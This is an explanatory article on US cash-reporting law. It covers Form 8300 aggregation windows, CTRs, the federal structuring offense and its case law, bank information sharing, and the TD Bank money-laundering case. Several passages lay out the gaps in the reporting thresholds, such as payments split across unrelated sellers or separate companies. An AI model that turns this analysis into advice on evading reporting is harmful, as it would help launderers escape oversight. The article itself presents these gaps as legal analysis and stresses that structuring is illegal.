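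If a customer agrees, even tacitly, to buy $36,000 of bullion from a gold dealer and makes four cash payments of $9,000, the dealer must report them because they are all part of one transaction. Similarly, a lawyer who charges by the hour might collect $8,000 in cash in the first month of a criminal case and $4,000 in the second. She has received $12,000 on one transaction, because the client is paying for legal services in one case.

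Only when a customer has made more than one deal does the business have to ask whether the deals are related.

### Deals within 24 hours

Any transactions between the same payer and recipient within 24 hours are related, whatever they are for. The 24 hours can start at any time of day, for example running from 11 a.m. on Tuesday to 11 a.m. on Wednesday (IRS, 2021). If a man buys a motorcycle for $9,000 in cash in the morning and returns that afternoon to buy another for his son, the dealer must file Form 8300.

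The rules apply no matter how the business keeps its books. Suppose a buyer at a one-day auction pays $9,240 in cash for one item and $1,732.50 for another. The auction house must report $10,972.50, even if it records each sale separately and sends two bills.

The regulation has no knowledge requirement for deals within 24 hours. If two salesmen at one dealership each sell the same man a $9,000 motorcycle on the same day, and neither tells the other, the dealership still seems to have to file a form. It might avoid a penalty, because the IRS generally grants relief to a business that used "ordinary business care and prudence", according to its *Instructions for Form 8300* (2023).

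IRS lawyers applied the 24-hour rule to insurance in Chief Counsel Advice 201044014. A hypothetical customer, John, bought two products from one insurance company on the same day in January 2009, which companion advice identifies as a single-premium annuity and a life insurance policy (IRS, 2011). In April he paid the company another $1,000 in cash. The IRS (2010) concluded that purchases within 24 hours are related by definition, whether or not the company has reason to connect them. The April payment took John's total above $10,000, so the company had to file a report.

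If the annuity cost $9,000 and each premium on the policy was $1,000, John would have paid exactly $10,000 in January, which requires no form, and $11,000 by April. The 24-hour rule made his purchases related, and the twelve-month rule then required the company to count the April payment with the earlier ones. If he had bought the policy two days after the annuity, the company would have had to combine them only if it had reason to know they were connected, as it might have if its agent had sold him both as parts of one estate plan.

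Two deals made on the same day can therefore affect reporting for months. Suppose a farmer leases two machines from one dealer on the same afternoon, each for $500 a month in cash. The dealer must combine the leases and file a report after the eleventh month, when the payments total $11,000. If the farmer instead signs the leases a week apart, always pays for them on different days, and gives the dealer no reason to connect them, the dealer never has to file, because each lease brings in only $6,000 a year.

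The farmer would have to keep the payments apart because the IRS looks at when the customer pays as well as when the customer makes each purchase. *Report of cash payments over $10,000 received in a trade or business*, a set of IRS questions and answers for car dealers, describes a dealer who sells a customer one car on January 31 and another on February 6. The customer pays $10,000 for each car on the same date. The IRS requires a form because the dealer received more than $10,000 within 24 hours, even though the sales were six days apart.

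### What gives a business "reason to know"?

Transactions more than 24 hours apart are related if the recipient "knows or has reason to know" that each is one of a series of connected transactions. A dealer, unlike a bank, can therefore break the rule by carelessly missing an obvious connection. The regulation doesn't define "reason to know", so businesses have to rely on examples from the IRS.

| What the customer does | Are the transactions related? |
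|---|---|
| Buys $9,000 of gold coins on each of three successive days | Yes, if the dealer knows or has reason to know that they are connected |
| Pays a travel agent $8,000 for a trip, then $3,000 two days later to add another person | Yes |
| Buys a car for $9,000, then pays the dealer $1,500 for repairs and accessories during the next year | No, unless the dealer knows or has reason to know of a connection, such as a condition of the sale |
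| Buys five cars during a year for $15,000 in total | No, unless the dealer knows or has reason to know that they are connected |
| Rents a taxi for one 12-hour shift after another under a single lease | Yes |

Transactions are most clearly connected when they follow from an earlier agreement, as with car accessories that the customer had to buy, or serve a common purpose, as with the trip. The coin example is less helpful because the IRS doesn't explain what would give the dealer reason to know that the purchases are connected. Three purchases of just under $10,000 on successive days should make most dealers wonder whether they are.

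In the taxi ruling, the IRS concluded from the companies' own leases that the companies knew or had reason to know that a driver's shifts were connected. Drivers usually rented cabs for 12 hours and paid from the day's fares. The companies argued that each shift was a separate lease because either side could end the arrangement at any time. But each driver signed only one lease, however many shifts he drove. That lease could last up to five months and included a charge for "steady drivers" who failed to come in or call.

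This seems right, but a company could remove much of the evidence that the IRS cited by having drivers sign a new lease for every shift and no longer charging them for missed shifts. Its records would still show the same driver returning every week, which might be enough to link the payments. In its 2021 fact sheet, the IRS simply told taxi companies to file when a driver's cash lease payments pass $10,000 within twelve months.

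The five-car example shows a limit to the twelve-month rule. The customer pays one dealer $15,000 in cash within a year, but the dealer doesn't add up the payments unless he has reason to connect the purchases. The IRS sometimes states the rule loosely. In the same fact sheet, it tells colleges to file when a year's cash from "one or more transactions" passes $10,000, leaving out the word "related".

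### Adding up the payments

If the first payment on a deal is more than $10,000, the business must report it within 15 days. If it is $10,000 or less, the business adds to it any later payments made within twelve months of the first. Once the total passes $10,000, the business has 15 days to report it. After that, the business must file again whenever payments it hasn't reported pass $10,000 within twelve months.

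Suppose a taxi driver pays a company $600 a week in cash. After 16 payments he has paid $9,600, and the 17th brings the total to $10,200, so the company must file a form. The count then restarts at zero, and the company must file again after the 34th and 51st payments. Over 52 weeks the driver pays $31,200, and the three forms cover all but the last $600.

If another customer pays $750 a month in cash to rent a workshop, the landlord receives only $9,000 in any twelve months and never has to file a report, even if the customer stays for ten years and pays $90,000 in total.

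| Cash paid on one lease | Total in a year | When the business must file |
|---|---|---|
| $600 a week | $31,200 | After payments 17, 34 and 51 |
| $1,000 a month | $12,000 | After payment 11, then after payment 22 |
| $750 a month | $9,000 | Never |

The IRS reference guide to the form gives the example of a customer who leases farm equipment for 24 months and pays $1,000 on the first of each month, starting in February 2015. The business must file by December 16, 2015, and again by November 16, 2016. It does not have to report the last two payments because they total only $2,000.

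The IRS tells businesses to file a report when they receive more than $10,000 within "any 12-month period", so a customer can't avoid one just by waiting for the anniversary of the first payment. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 in January, $6,000 in December and $5,000 the following February, all on one contract. By then the first payment is too old to count, but the other two total $11,000, so the business must file.

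As with a CTR, a total of exactly $10,000 doesn't trigger a report. In an example from the IRS regulation, a business reports a first payment of $11,000, then receives $4,000 in February and $6,000 in March. These two later payments total exactly $10,000, so the business doesn't file another report until a $12,000 payment in May brings the new total to $22,000.

Under the regulation, a business "may" combine two reports that would fall due for payments within a 15-day period. IRS lawyer Charles Hall seems to go further in a January 2024 memo on cannabis businesses, reprinted in Ezel's *Form 8300 guidance for legalized-substance businesses*. In his example, a shop owes a grower money on three invoices. It pays $19,000 on October 1, spread across all three, and $23,000 on October 11.

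Hall treats the invoices as related because the shop paid toward several at once. He concludes that the grower must report the whole $42,000 on one form, and that a grower who has already filed the form for $19,000 must amend it. If the second payment comes on October 17 instead, the grower files two forms. Hall's memo isn't binding precedent, and a grower who filed two forms in the first case would have a good argument that the regulation allowed it.

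A refund doesn't cancel the duty to report. The IRS gives the example of a couple who buy a $16,000 boat with currency, cancel the next day and get a refund by company check. The dealer must still file a report. Otherwise a launderer could exchange currency for a dealer's check without being reported.

If a business has missed several forms for one customer, an IRS examiner may ask it to file a single summary. But the examiner should still base the penalties on the number of missed forms, according to Dusenberry (2018), in *Form 8300, Report of Cash Payments Over $10,000*. At 2024 rates, a taxi company that negligently missed all three forms for the driver above would owe $930. If it had intentionally disregarded the rule, it would owe at least $31,520 a form, or $94,560 in total.

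### Branches and sister companies

For Form 8300, each store, branch or department normally counts as a separate recipient. A branch does not count separately if it, or a central office linking it to other branches, would have reason to know, in the ordinary course of business, who pays cash at those other branches.

The IRS regulation illustrates the exception with a commodities broker. A customer buys futures contracts with $7,500 in cash at one branch and $5,000 in cash at another on the same day. Both branches send the details to a central unit that settles his account, so the broker must report $12,500. By contrast, if a gambler bets $3,000 in cash at each of five racetrack windows, $15,000 in all, the track does not have to file a report if no one at a window or in a central unit would have reason to know who bet at the other windows.

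The starting rule for banks is the opposite, because all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. But a racetrack, like a bank, has some reason to keep its records separate, because linking its betting windows would require it to start adding bets together.

In his memo, Hall considers a cannabis grower and a shop in the same ownership group. If they have different tax numbers, the IRS treats them as separate legal entities. The grower must then report more than $10,000 in cash that it receives from the shop, even if they share a safe and the cash changes owners only in the accounts.

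Hall was discussing payments from one company to the other. He didn't say whether a customer's payments to both should count together, but his reasoning suggests each company would count as a separate recipient. If so, an owner with two separately incorporated dealerships could sell the same customer a $9,000 car at each on the same day without filing a report. The taxi ruling also involved two companies, but the IRS didn't decide whether to combine a driver's payments to both.

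### Agents who pay or receive cash

Cash that a customer sends with someone else still counts toward the customer's total. Suppose a woman pays a jeweler $6,000 and her assistant brings another $6,000 for her that afternoon. The jeweler must report $12,000. If he knows or has reason to know that the assistant was acting for her, he must also identify both of them.

The rules are less clear when one agent pays for several unrelated customers. The regulation treats transactions between "a payer (or its agent)" and the recipient as related, which suggests a separate total for each customer. But the IRS fact sheet refers to cash "from the same payer or agent", which could mean that the agent's payments for all the customers are added together.

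The IRS is also stricter than FinCEN about the drivers who transport cash. FinCEN lets a bank name an armored-car company instead of its driver. According to Hall's memo, a business that files Form 8300 must give the driver's Social Security number and tell the driver by the following January that it has reported the cash. Hall wrote that the IRS was working on more guidance about cash couriers.

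An agent who receives cash from a client may also have to report it. Suppose a client gives a lawyer $75,000 in cash to buy land. The lawyer must report it unless he spends all of it in cash within 15 days, in a deal that the seller has to report, and gives the seller the client's details. Without this exception, he and the seller would both report the same money.

### Which checks and money orders count as cash?

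A customer could try to avoid Form 8300 by exchanging banknotes for cashier's checks or money orders before going to the dealer. In 1990 Congress expanded the definition of cash to cover some of these instruments, and the amended regulation took effect in February 1992.

A cashier's check, bank draft, traveler's check or money order counts as cash if its face value is $10,000 or less and the customer uses it in certain retail sales. These are sales of collectibles, durable consumer goods priced above $10,000 (such as cars and boats), and trips or events costing more than $10,000 in total. Personal checks, wire transfers and card payments never count as cash.

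If a customer pays for a $12,000 car with a single cashier's check, the dealer files nothing, because the check is above $10,000. If she pays with a $6,000 cashier's check and $6,000 in banknotes, the dealer must file. This difference makes more sense given that a bank must file a CTR when it sells a $12,000 cashier's check for currency, but may have nothing to file when it sells a $6,000 one.

The type of sale also matters. If a man buys $10,500 of lumber and hardware with a $10,000 cashier's check and $500 in banknotes, the purchase triggers no report, because none of the items is a durable good priced above $10,000.

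Cashier's checks that come from a bank loan are exempt. A check or money order used to pay an installment generally doesn't count either, if the dealer regularly sells on similar terms and the customer pays no more than half the price in the first 60 days. For example, if a man pays for a $30,000 car at $600 a week in banknotes, the dealer must file after the 17th payment. If he pays with a $600 money order each week instead, the dealer may never have to file.

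The exceptions don't apply, in retail sales or elsewhere, if the recipient knows that the customer is using the instruments to avoid a report. The IRS's *Examination Techniques for Form 8300 Industries* (2021) describes a lawyer whose client pays with twenty-two $500 money orders from five money services businesses. The IRS concludes that the lawyer has to file because he "should have known" what the client was doing. The regulation requires that the recipient actually "knows", so the IRS's standard for lawyers may be stricter than the law.

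### The suspended rule on digital assets

In 2021 Congress amended section 6050I to treat digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, as cash. A business that received more than $10,000 of them in one transaction or in related transactions would have to file a report. But the Treasury and the IRS have said that businesses don't have to count digital assets until the agencies issue regulations, according to Blockworks' *IRS says businesses can hold off on reporting crypto, for now*.

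The IRS revised its manual in February 2026, but the manual's definition of cash still doesn't include digital assets, so the duty to report them appears to remain suspended. Coin Center, a crypto think tank, is also challenging the amendment in court as unconstitutional. It regained the right to sue the Treasury and the IRS in August 2024, according to CoinDesk's *Coin Center Wins Right to Sue U.S. Treasury, IRS Again* (2024).

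### One day compared with twelve months

A one-day window would miss much of the cash that Form 8300 is meant to cover, because customers often pay for expensive things over time. With that window, the taxi company would never report the driver who pays $31,200 a year in weekly installments. A twelve-month window includes such payments, which the business can usually link through a contract or customer file.

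A twelve-month window would be much harder to apply at a bank, which adds up cash whatever it is for. Suppose a shop deposits $1,000 in cash on each of 250 working days. Its bank files no CTRs on those deposits today. If the bank added them up over twelve months and started a new count after each report, it would file 22 a year. Form 8300 can use the longer window without producing so many reports because the business leaves out payments on unrelated deals.

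The following table compares depositing cash at a bank with paying the same amounts to a business. It assumes the bank knows who made the deposits.

| When he hands over the cash | Does the bank file a CTR? | Does the business file Form 8300? |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 at 4 p.m. on Monday and $5,000 at 10 a.m. on Tuesday | Only if both count toward the same business day | Yes |
| $6,000 on Saturday morning and $5,000 on Monday morning | Yes, if the bank posts both on Monday | Only if both are for one deal or for related deals |
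| $600 a week for a year | No | Yes, three times, if the payments are for one deal or for related deals |
| $3,000 on each of five days during a year, each for an unrelated purchase | No | No |
| $9,000 in January and $9,000 in March of the next year, for one deal | No | No |

As the first two rows show, the 24-hour rule isn't always stricter than the bank's business day. It adds together payments made on either side of a bank's cut-off time, but it doesn't cover a whole weekend.

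Spreading cash over several days can avoid a CTR, but it doesn't avoid a Form 8300 when the customer is paying for one car. If a customer instead buys $9,000 of gold coins with cash from each of three unrelated dealers, none of them has to file, because Form 8300 doesn't require a business to count what the customer pays to unrelated sellers.

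## What does the law do about cash spread over several days, banks or people?

Banks have the same gap as the gold dealers. Suppose a woman has $90,000 in cash and wants none of it reported on a CTR. She could deposit $9,000 at one bank on each of ten business days, or $9,000 at each of ten banks in one day. She could also give ten couriers $9,000 each to deposit in their own accounts at one bank, without telling the bank that the money is hers.

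Spreading cash over several days, banks or people doesn't require a CTR. A bank adds up one business day's cash at its own branches, and only when it knows whose cash it is. No rule requires it to include transactions at other banks, and it couldn't do so on its own because it doesn't see their records.

Congress did not close these gaps by changing how banks count. In 1986 it made it a crime to use them on purpose.

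### A crime without a window

The offense is in section 5324 of title 31, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Three things are crimes under this section if a person does them "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules:

- causing a bank not to file a report it owes, or trying to
- causing a bank to file a false or incomplete report, or trying to
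- structuring a transaction, trying to, or helping someone else do it

A Treasury regulation, section 1010.314 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Structured transactions*), contains a matching ban. Its definition of structuring covers cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", wording that FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) repeats. It also covers people who act together or for someone else. All three ways of hiding the $90,000 are therefore illegal if the woman chose them to avoid CTRs. A courier who knows the plan can also be guilty, but one who thinks he is doing a friend a favor lacks the necessary purpose.

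In 2001 Congress added a parallel ban for Form 8300. If the customer who bought coins from three dealers divided his purchases to avoid the form, he committed a crime even though no dealer had to file one.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Zayas* (2025) explains how the first and third bans differ. If a man withdraws $9,000 a day from his bank on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday to avoid a CTR, he is guilty of structuring under the third ban, even though the bank never has to file a report. If he makes all three withdrawals on Monday at different branches, and the bank knows about them, the bank must file a CTR, and he has broken the first ban by trying to prevent it.

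According to the government, an 87-year-old woman wired Matthew Zayas $25,000 in December 2018 after a caller pretended to be her grandson. Within hours he withdrew $8,000 from a Wells Fargo branch, and the next day he withdrew $8,100 and $8,500 from two other branches. Prosecutors charged him under the first ban, so they had to show that the bank was required to file a report, which they could do only because the second day's withdrawals came to $16,600. The jury convicted him on that charge and acquitted him of money laundering, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

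| How someone deposits $90,000 to avoid CTRs | Does a bank owe a CTR? | Which ban applies? |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 a day at one bank for ten business days | No | Structuring |
| $9,000 at each of ten banks on one day | No | Structuring |
| Ten couriers with $9,000 each at one bank, which doesn't know they act for one owner | No | Structuring |
| $9,000 at each of ten branches of one bank on one day, with the bank's knowledge | Yes | Trying to stop a report the bank owes |

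### Which small transactions make up one offense?

If someone makes ten deposits to avoid CTRs, prosecutors also have to decide whether to charge him with one crime or ten.

The Seventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Davenport* (1991) concerned a couple who made ten cash deposits, each under $10,000, at branches of two banks over two weeks in November 1987. The deposits totaled $81,500, out of about $100,000 in cash that the couple said was an inheritance. Prosecutors charged the $81,500 as one act of structuring and also charged each of the ten deposits as a separate crime.

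The court threw out the ten extra charges. It held that "the structuring itself, and not the individual deposit, is the unit of crime". The judges could think of no reason why a person who split a sum into 100 deposits should be ten times as guilty as someone who split the same sum into ten.

The Davenports also argued that they had lawfully avoided the reporting rule, as a taxpayer may avoid a tax, because on most days their banks had nothing to report. The court replied that Congress had aimed the law at customers who break up their cash to keep banks from having to report it.

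In *United States v. Lang* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit followed *Davenport*. Prosecutors had charged Jerry Lang with 85 counts of structuring, each for cashing one check of less than $10,000, and a jury convicted him on 70. But cashing a single check that small can't be structuring, because it wouldn't have caused a report anyway. The government explained on appeal that Lang had received 21 payments of more than $10,000, each broken into smaller checks. The indictment didn't group the checks that way, so the court ordered the whole indictment dismissed.

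*Lang* left some doubt about a person who never has more than $10,000 at one time. Robert Sperrazza, a doctor in Georgia, received a bundle of patients' checks each week, usually worth several thousand dollars. He cashed them about every ten days and never took more than $10,000. In 2008 he cashed checks on 36 days, taking between $9,000 and $10,000 on 24 of them. He told a partner that he wanted to avoid reports that would involve the IRS.

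The Eleventh Circuit upheld the defendant's conviction in *United States v. Sperrazza* (2015). Each count must cover at least two transactions that together exceed $10,000, but the defendant does not need to have held all the money at once. The Seventh and Eighth Circuits had already reached the same conclusion.

Judge Rosenbaum agreed that Sperrazza was guilty, but she thought the majority's rule went too far. Under it, a person who earned $9,000 a week and deposited it in cash every payday could be guilty of structuring if he wanted to avoid a report. She cited a 1986 Senate report, which said that someone who splits $18,000 between two banks or two days to avoid reports is guilty, but someone who splits $2,000 into four parts is not, because $2,000 would not have caused a report anyway. In her view, a person could "split" a sum only if he first controlled it.

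Her concern is reasonable, because almost any series of small deposits will eventually pass $10,000. To protect ordinary customers, the majority relied on the requirement that prosecutors prove purpose. That was enough in Sperrazza's case, because his partner testified about what Sperrazza had said, but the protection is weaker when the jury has to infer purpose from the deposits themselves.

The case also shows that transactions in different years can belong to a single count. Prosecutors had charged Sperrazza with one count for 2007 and another for 2008. They later conceded that they should have charged one count covering both years, because the statute doesn't divide a course of structuring into periods of twelve months or any other length. Sperrazza had not raised the point, so both counts stood. The court also upheld an order that he forfeit the full $870,238.99 he had structured, although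 he had earned the money lawfully and eventually paid the tax.

### Must the customer know that structuring is illegal?

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official there told him that the casino would have to report the cash but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. He learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

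Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but argued that he could not be guilty unless he also knew that avoiding them was a crime. The law then punished only a person who broke the rule "willfully".

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court sided with Ratzlaf by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Her example was a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of $19,000 once, because she thinks fewer reports will reduce her risk of a tax audit. Under the government's reading, she was a criminal even if she had never heard of the offense. The Treasury had proposed that banks tell customers about the offense, but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

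The decision was a serious problem for prosecutors, who generally had no evidence of what defendants knew about the law. They had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted asked courts to overturn their convictions, according to *Structuring*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the test for structuring in September 1994, eight months after the decision.

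Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement, so the defendant must still have known about it. Ginsburg's shopkeeper would be guilty today, but she would not be if she made the same twice-weekly deposits because she was afraid of carrying $19,000 through the street.

### A twelve-month window for the penalty

Structuring carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This rises to ten years, and the maximum fine doubles, if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal acts involving a total of more than $100,000 within twelve months.

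A court uses this window to add up transactions that are already illegal and determine how severely it may punish them, whereas a car dealer uses the Form 8300 window to add up lawful payments and find out whether he must file. A shop that deposits $9,000 a week passes $100,000 in the twelfth week. If the owner makes those deposits to avoid CTRs, she faces the higher maximum from that point, but if they are innocent, there is no illegal activity to add up. An owner who structures $8,000 a month never reaches the higher maximum this way, because her total is only $96,000 in any twelve months.

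Congress had used the same formula earlier for banks that failed to file. In the Bank of New England case, the trial judge told the jury that the twelve months were a "shifting period", so jurors could choose any twelve months, not just a calendar year, in which the unreported transactions exceeded $100,000.

The window mattered a great deal to the bank because a single failure to file was then only a misdemeanor, with a maximum fine of $1,000. As part of a pattern, it was a felony with a maximum fine of $500,000. The bank had failed to report 31 withdrawals, and the First Circuit described two ways of counting the felonies:

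| Approach | Which failures are felonies? | Felonies in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | Only those after the total reaches $100,000 | 21 |
| Eleventh Circuit | All those in the pattern, once the total passes $100,000 | 31 |

The First Circuit chose the second method. The law punished a violation committed "as part of" a pattern, and the first failure is as much a part of the pattern as the last. An advantage of the Ninth Circuit's method is that events months later don't make a failure more serious. The choice made no difference to the bank, whose fine was well below the maximum under either method.

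The number of felonies matters less for structuring, because under *Davenport* a whole series of deposits is one offense, which carries up to five years in prison even without a pattern. Alleging a pattern of more than $100,000 also doesn't fix a badly drafted charge. Lang's indictment included that allegation, but the court held that it affected only the penalty and didn't combine his 85 checks into larger transactions.

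### What banks can report and share

A bank can report a pattern such as $9,000 deposited every day for ten days in a SAR, but not in a CTR. The $5,000 minimum for a SAR applies to the total of the suspicious transactions, even if they took place on different days. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the facts that call for a SAR, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to the same FinCEN guidance.

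FinCEN also says a bank's compliance program should be able to detect structuring. How closely the bank must watch depends on its customers, products and locations.

This monitoring is expensive, and many of the customers it flags are honest. Treasury Under Secretary Hurley called the time and money spent on reporting legitimate businesses for suspected structuring inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

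SARs are less useful when the cash goes to ten banks. Each bank sees one deposit of $9,000, which may look ordinary. The banks would have to share information to see the pattern.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks that register with its program share information with one another about suspected money laundering, fraud and certain other crimes, and it protects them from liability for doing so. FinCEN updated its guidance on June 12, 2026, and confirmed that banks may share this information in real time, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026).

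A bank may send information to another registered bank even if it has no reason to think the other bank's customers are involved, according to the OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks. For example, it can share surveillance video or signs that several accounts have the same identifying details. If one of the ten banks became suspicious of the $9,000 deposit, it could therefore ask the others whether they had seen the same woman.

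But sharing is voluntary, and one bank has to become suspicious first. Sharing also doesn't make deposits at one bank count toward another's CTR threshold. If the ten banks discovered that the woman had deposited $90,000 among them, each might have to file a SAR, but none would have to file a CTR, because each had received only $9,000.

A separate program requires banks to search their records in response to official inquiries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Terrorist/Anti-Money Laundering Information-Sharing by Financial Institutions under FINCEN's Regulations*. These searches can connect transactions at many banks, but only once investigators know whom or what to look for.

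### Purpose compared with counting

A rule based on purpose is much harder to avoid than one based on a time window, because waiting another day or using another bank doesn't help. One Florida couple went to prison even though they had traveled from the Ocala area to Jacksonville, Orlando and Tampa to make deposits of less than $10,000 at different credit unions and branches. They also wrote themselves more than 1,750 checks for cash in about a year, or nearly five a day, according to the inspector general of the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits.

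The customer's purpose is hard to prove because defendants rarely state it, so juries usually infer it from unusual patterns. Zayas's account had never had a deposit or withdrawal of more than $1,500 before the $25,000 arrived, and he took out almost all of the money in three withdrawals just below the threshold.

Other patterns are more ambiguous. FinCEN describes a case in which the owner of a limousine service made about 15 cash deposits totaling roughly $140,000 over five months. All but two were between $9,000 and $9,900. A judge convicted him of one structuring charge and acquitted him of another.

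Detection also tends to come late. Sperrazza had structured cash for two years before officers searched his home in an unrelated investigation and found about $24,000, some of it in an envelope marked "clean". Wells Fargo began investigating Zayas only after the sender recalled her wire, and by then he had already taken the cash. A few appeals cases can't show how long structuring usually goes unnoticed, partly because they exclude people who were never caught.

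The same-day rule brought the Davenports to the government's attention sooner. They made several of their deposits at different branches of one bank on the same day. The bank added these deposits together and reported them, and the IRS sent an agent to ask questions. Mrs. Davenport, a bank teller, readily admitted that they had split the money to avoid reports. If they had made only one deposit a day at each bank, neither bank would have owed a CTR, and the IRS might never have sent an agent.

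## How reliably can cash be traced to the person behind it?

The IRS could question the Davenports because their bank's reports led to them. If the bank had reported the same total under someone else's name, the IRS agent would have visited the wrong people.

A bank that files a CTR must verify and record the name and address of whoever presents the cash. If that individual is acting for someone else, the bank must also record the other person's identity, account number and any Social Security or taxpayer number, according to the *Statement Of Facts* agreed in the Department of Justice's criminal case against TD Bank. Each person gets a separate entry on the form, and the bank ticks one of four boxes, described in FinCEN slides, to show that person's role.

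| Box | Whom it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Someone acting for himself | A man who deposits $12,000 in his own account |
| 2b | Someone acting for another person | A manager who deposits $12,000 in a restaurant's account |
| 2c | The person for whom someone else is acting | The restaurant |
| 2d | A courier service hired by the person whose cash it carries | An armored-car company hired by the restaurant |

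The manager's deposit needs two entries, one for him and one for the restaurant. If the bank instead lists only the restaurant's owner and ticks box 2a, the report still gives the right amount but omits the manager. If he also deposits $12,000 for each of two other companies and the bank makes the same mistake, an investigator who reads all three reports can't tell that one man brought in all $36,000.

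### When the bank doesn't know who came in

A bank doesn't have to identify someone who deposits $4,000 in cash, so it may not discover until after the customers have left that several deposits together require a CTR. FinCEN addressed this problem in a 1992 ruling, *How should a financial institution complete a CTR*.

In one example, an auditor reviewing the previous day's cash transactions finds five deposits to a department store's account, totaling $25,000. The store's employees made them at three of the bank's branches. The bank must file a CTR, but nobody recorded which employees made the deposits. FinCEN encouraged the bank to search its records or phone the store. If that failed, the bank could tick a box to show that some information was missing because the report combined several transactions.

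In another example, a woman withdraws $4,000 from a joint account and her husband withdraws $7,000 the same day from the same teller. The teller realizes the total is above $10,000, takes the husband's details, and is encouraged to ask him for his wife's. In a third example, some of the cash arrives through a night depository and the rest over the counter at two branches. The bank can look up the people who came in if the tellers remember them, so the names on a CTR can depend on a teller's memory.

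FinCEN required banks to provide whatever information was "reasonably available", but did not say how hard they had to look. One bank might give up after an unanswered phone call, while another might watch hours of security video.

The bank always had to give the number of transactions, the number of branches and the branches' zip codes. So an investigator could see that the department store's $25,000 arrived in five deposits at three places, even if the report named none of the people who brought the cash.

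The "aggregate transactions" box on today's form serves a similar purpose. A bank can tick it instead of naming the people who made small deposits, but not if it identified even one of them, according to a BankersOnline forum post that quotes FinCEN's filing instructions. This is slightly odd, because a bank that takes more care to identify depositors loses a convenient way to explain the names it is missing.

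The current box is also narrower than the one in the 1992 ruling. In that ruling, FinCEN let a bank tick the box when a wife deposited $3,000 without giving her details and her husband deposited $12,000 later that day. The current box doesn't cover that case, because the husband's deposit is above the threshold and the bank has identified him.

The allowance makes sense for small deposits, because the bank had no reason to ask for identification at the time. When someone deposits $12,000 in cash, the teller knows immediately that the bank must file a CTR and can ask for identification.

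### How one man moved $474 million through TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, and its US parent company agreed to plead guilty to Bank Secrecy Act offenses, and the bank also pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy. The criminal cases cost them about $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, and FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty. These sums covered much more than faulty CTRs. For instance, the bank had left about $18.3 trillion of activity out of its automated monitoring over six years.

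Some of the evidence comes from FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank. The bank admitted the facts in the Justice Department's statement but neither admitted nor denied the additional facts in FinCEN's order.

Da Ying Sze, whom the bank's employees knew as David, was one of its most active cash depositors. His network took in cash from drug sales and other crimes. He recruited nominees, people who lend their names to someone else's business, to set up shell companies and open accounts. He also used existing accounts that hadn't attracted suspicion. He carried cash into the branches and deposited it, although he neither owned the accounts nor had authority to sign for them. He moved the money on almost immediately by wire transfer or by buying official bank checks, which resemble cashier's checks.

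Between January 2018 and February 2021, the network moved about $474 million through TD Bank in this way. Sze told investigators that he had tried many financial institutions and that TD Bank had by far the most permissive policies. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to laundering more than $653 million in all, running an unlicensed money transmitting business and bribing bank employees.

On July 21, 2020, a security camera at a branch in midtown Manhattan photographed Sze making a $372,000 cash transaction while the account holder sat in the background and took no part. Sze made another cash transaction for $290,000 at a different branch that day. Because he conducted both, the bank's reports for that day should have attributed at least $662,000 in cash to him. Instead, the CTR for the first transaction listed the shell companies and their nominee owners as acting on their own behalf.

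The Justice Department counted 564 CTRs, filed between June 2019 and February 2021, that wrongly failed to name Sze as the conductor. They covered $412,876,589, an average of about $732,000 each. Only 20 CTRs on accounts linked to the network contained any sign of his involvement.

Sze didn't need to keep each deposit below $10,000 if he could keep his name off the reports. The government received accurate reports of huge amounts of cash entering these accounts, but they identified the nominees. In one case, FinCEN matched a picture of Sze at the counter with a CTR that covered more than $3 million in cash deposits across 29 locations but didn't mention him.

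### Why the reports left Sze out

TD Bank's training materials told employees to name whoever "physically conducts the transaction" on the CTR, but the bank's software automatically filled in the account holder's details. If an employee accepted those details, the report looked complete but left out the person who brought the cash.

Some employees later said they thought they didn't have to name Sze if the account holder was also present, but FinCEN's instructions required them to identify everyone who conducted the transaction. On many other occasions, the account holder wasn't there. At least once, Sze showed an employee a photo of the account holder's identification on his phone, and the employee accepted it.

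Sze also gave employees more than $57,000 in retail gift cards. One of them, Aquino, processed about 1,680 official bank checks worth more than $92 million for the network. He received more than $11,000 in gift cards, according to prosecutors' allegations described by the law firm Willkie (2026). A cash deposit of more than $10,000 paid for nearly every check. Aquino knew that Sze was making the deposits but never named him as the conductor, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty*.

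Dozens of employees at many branches made the same omission, so bribery probably doesn't explain all 564 reports. The prefilled form and poor training are a simpler explanation for most of them. But the gift cards would have made employees less inclined to correct the form, and the records don't clearly show which omissions were careless and which were corrupt.

Many employees recognized Sze and knew he was using other people's accounts, so the case also differs from the problem of two tellers who each know about only one deposit. One store manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." When a branch employee asked how the activity could not be money laundering, a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

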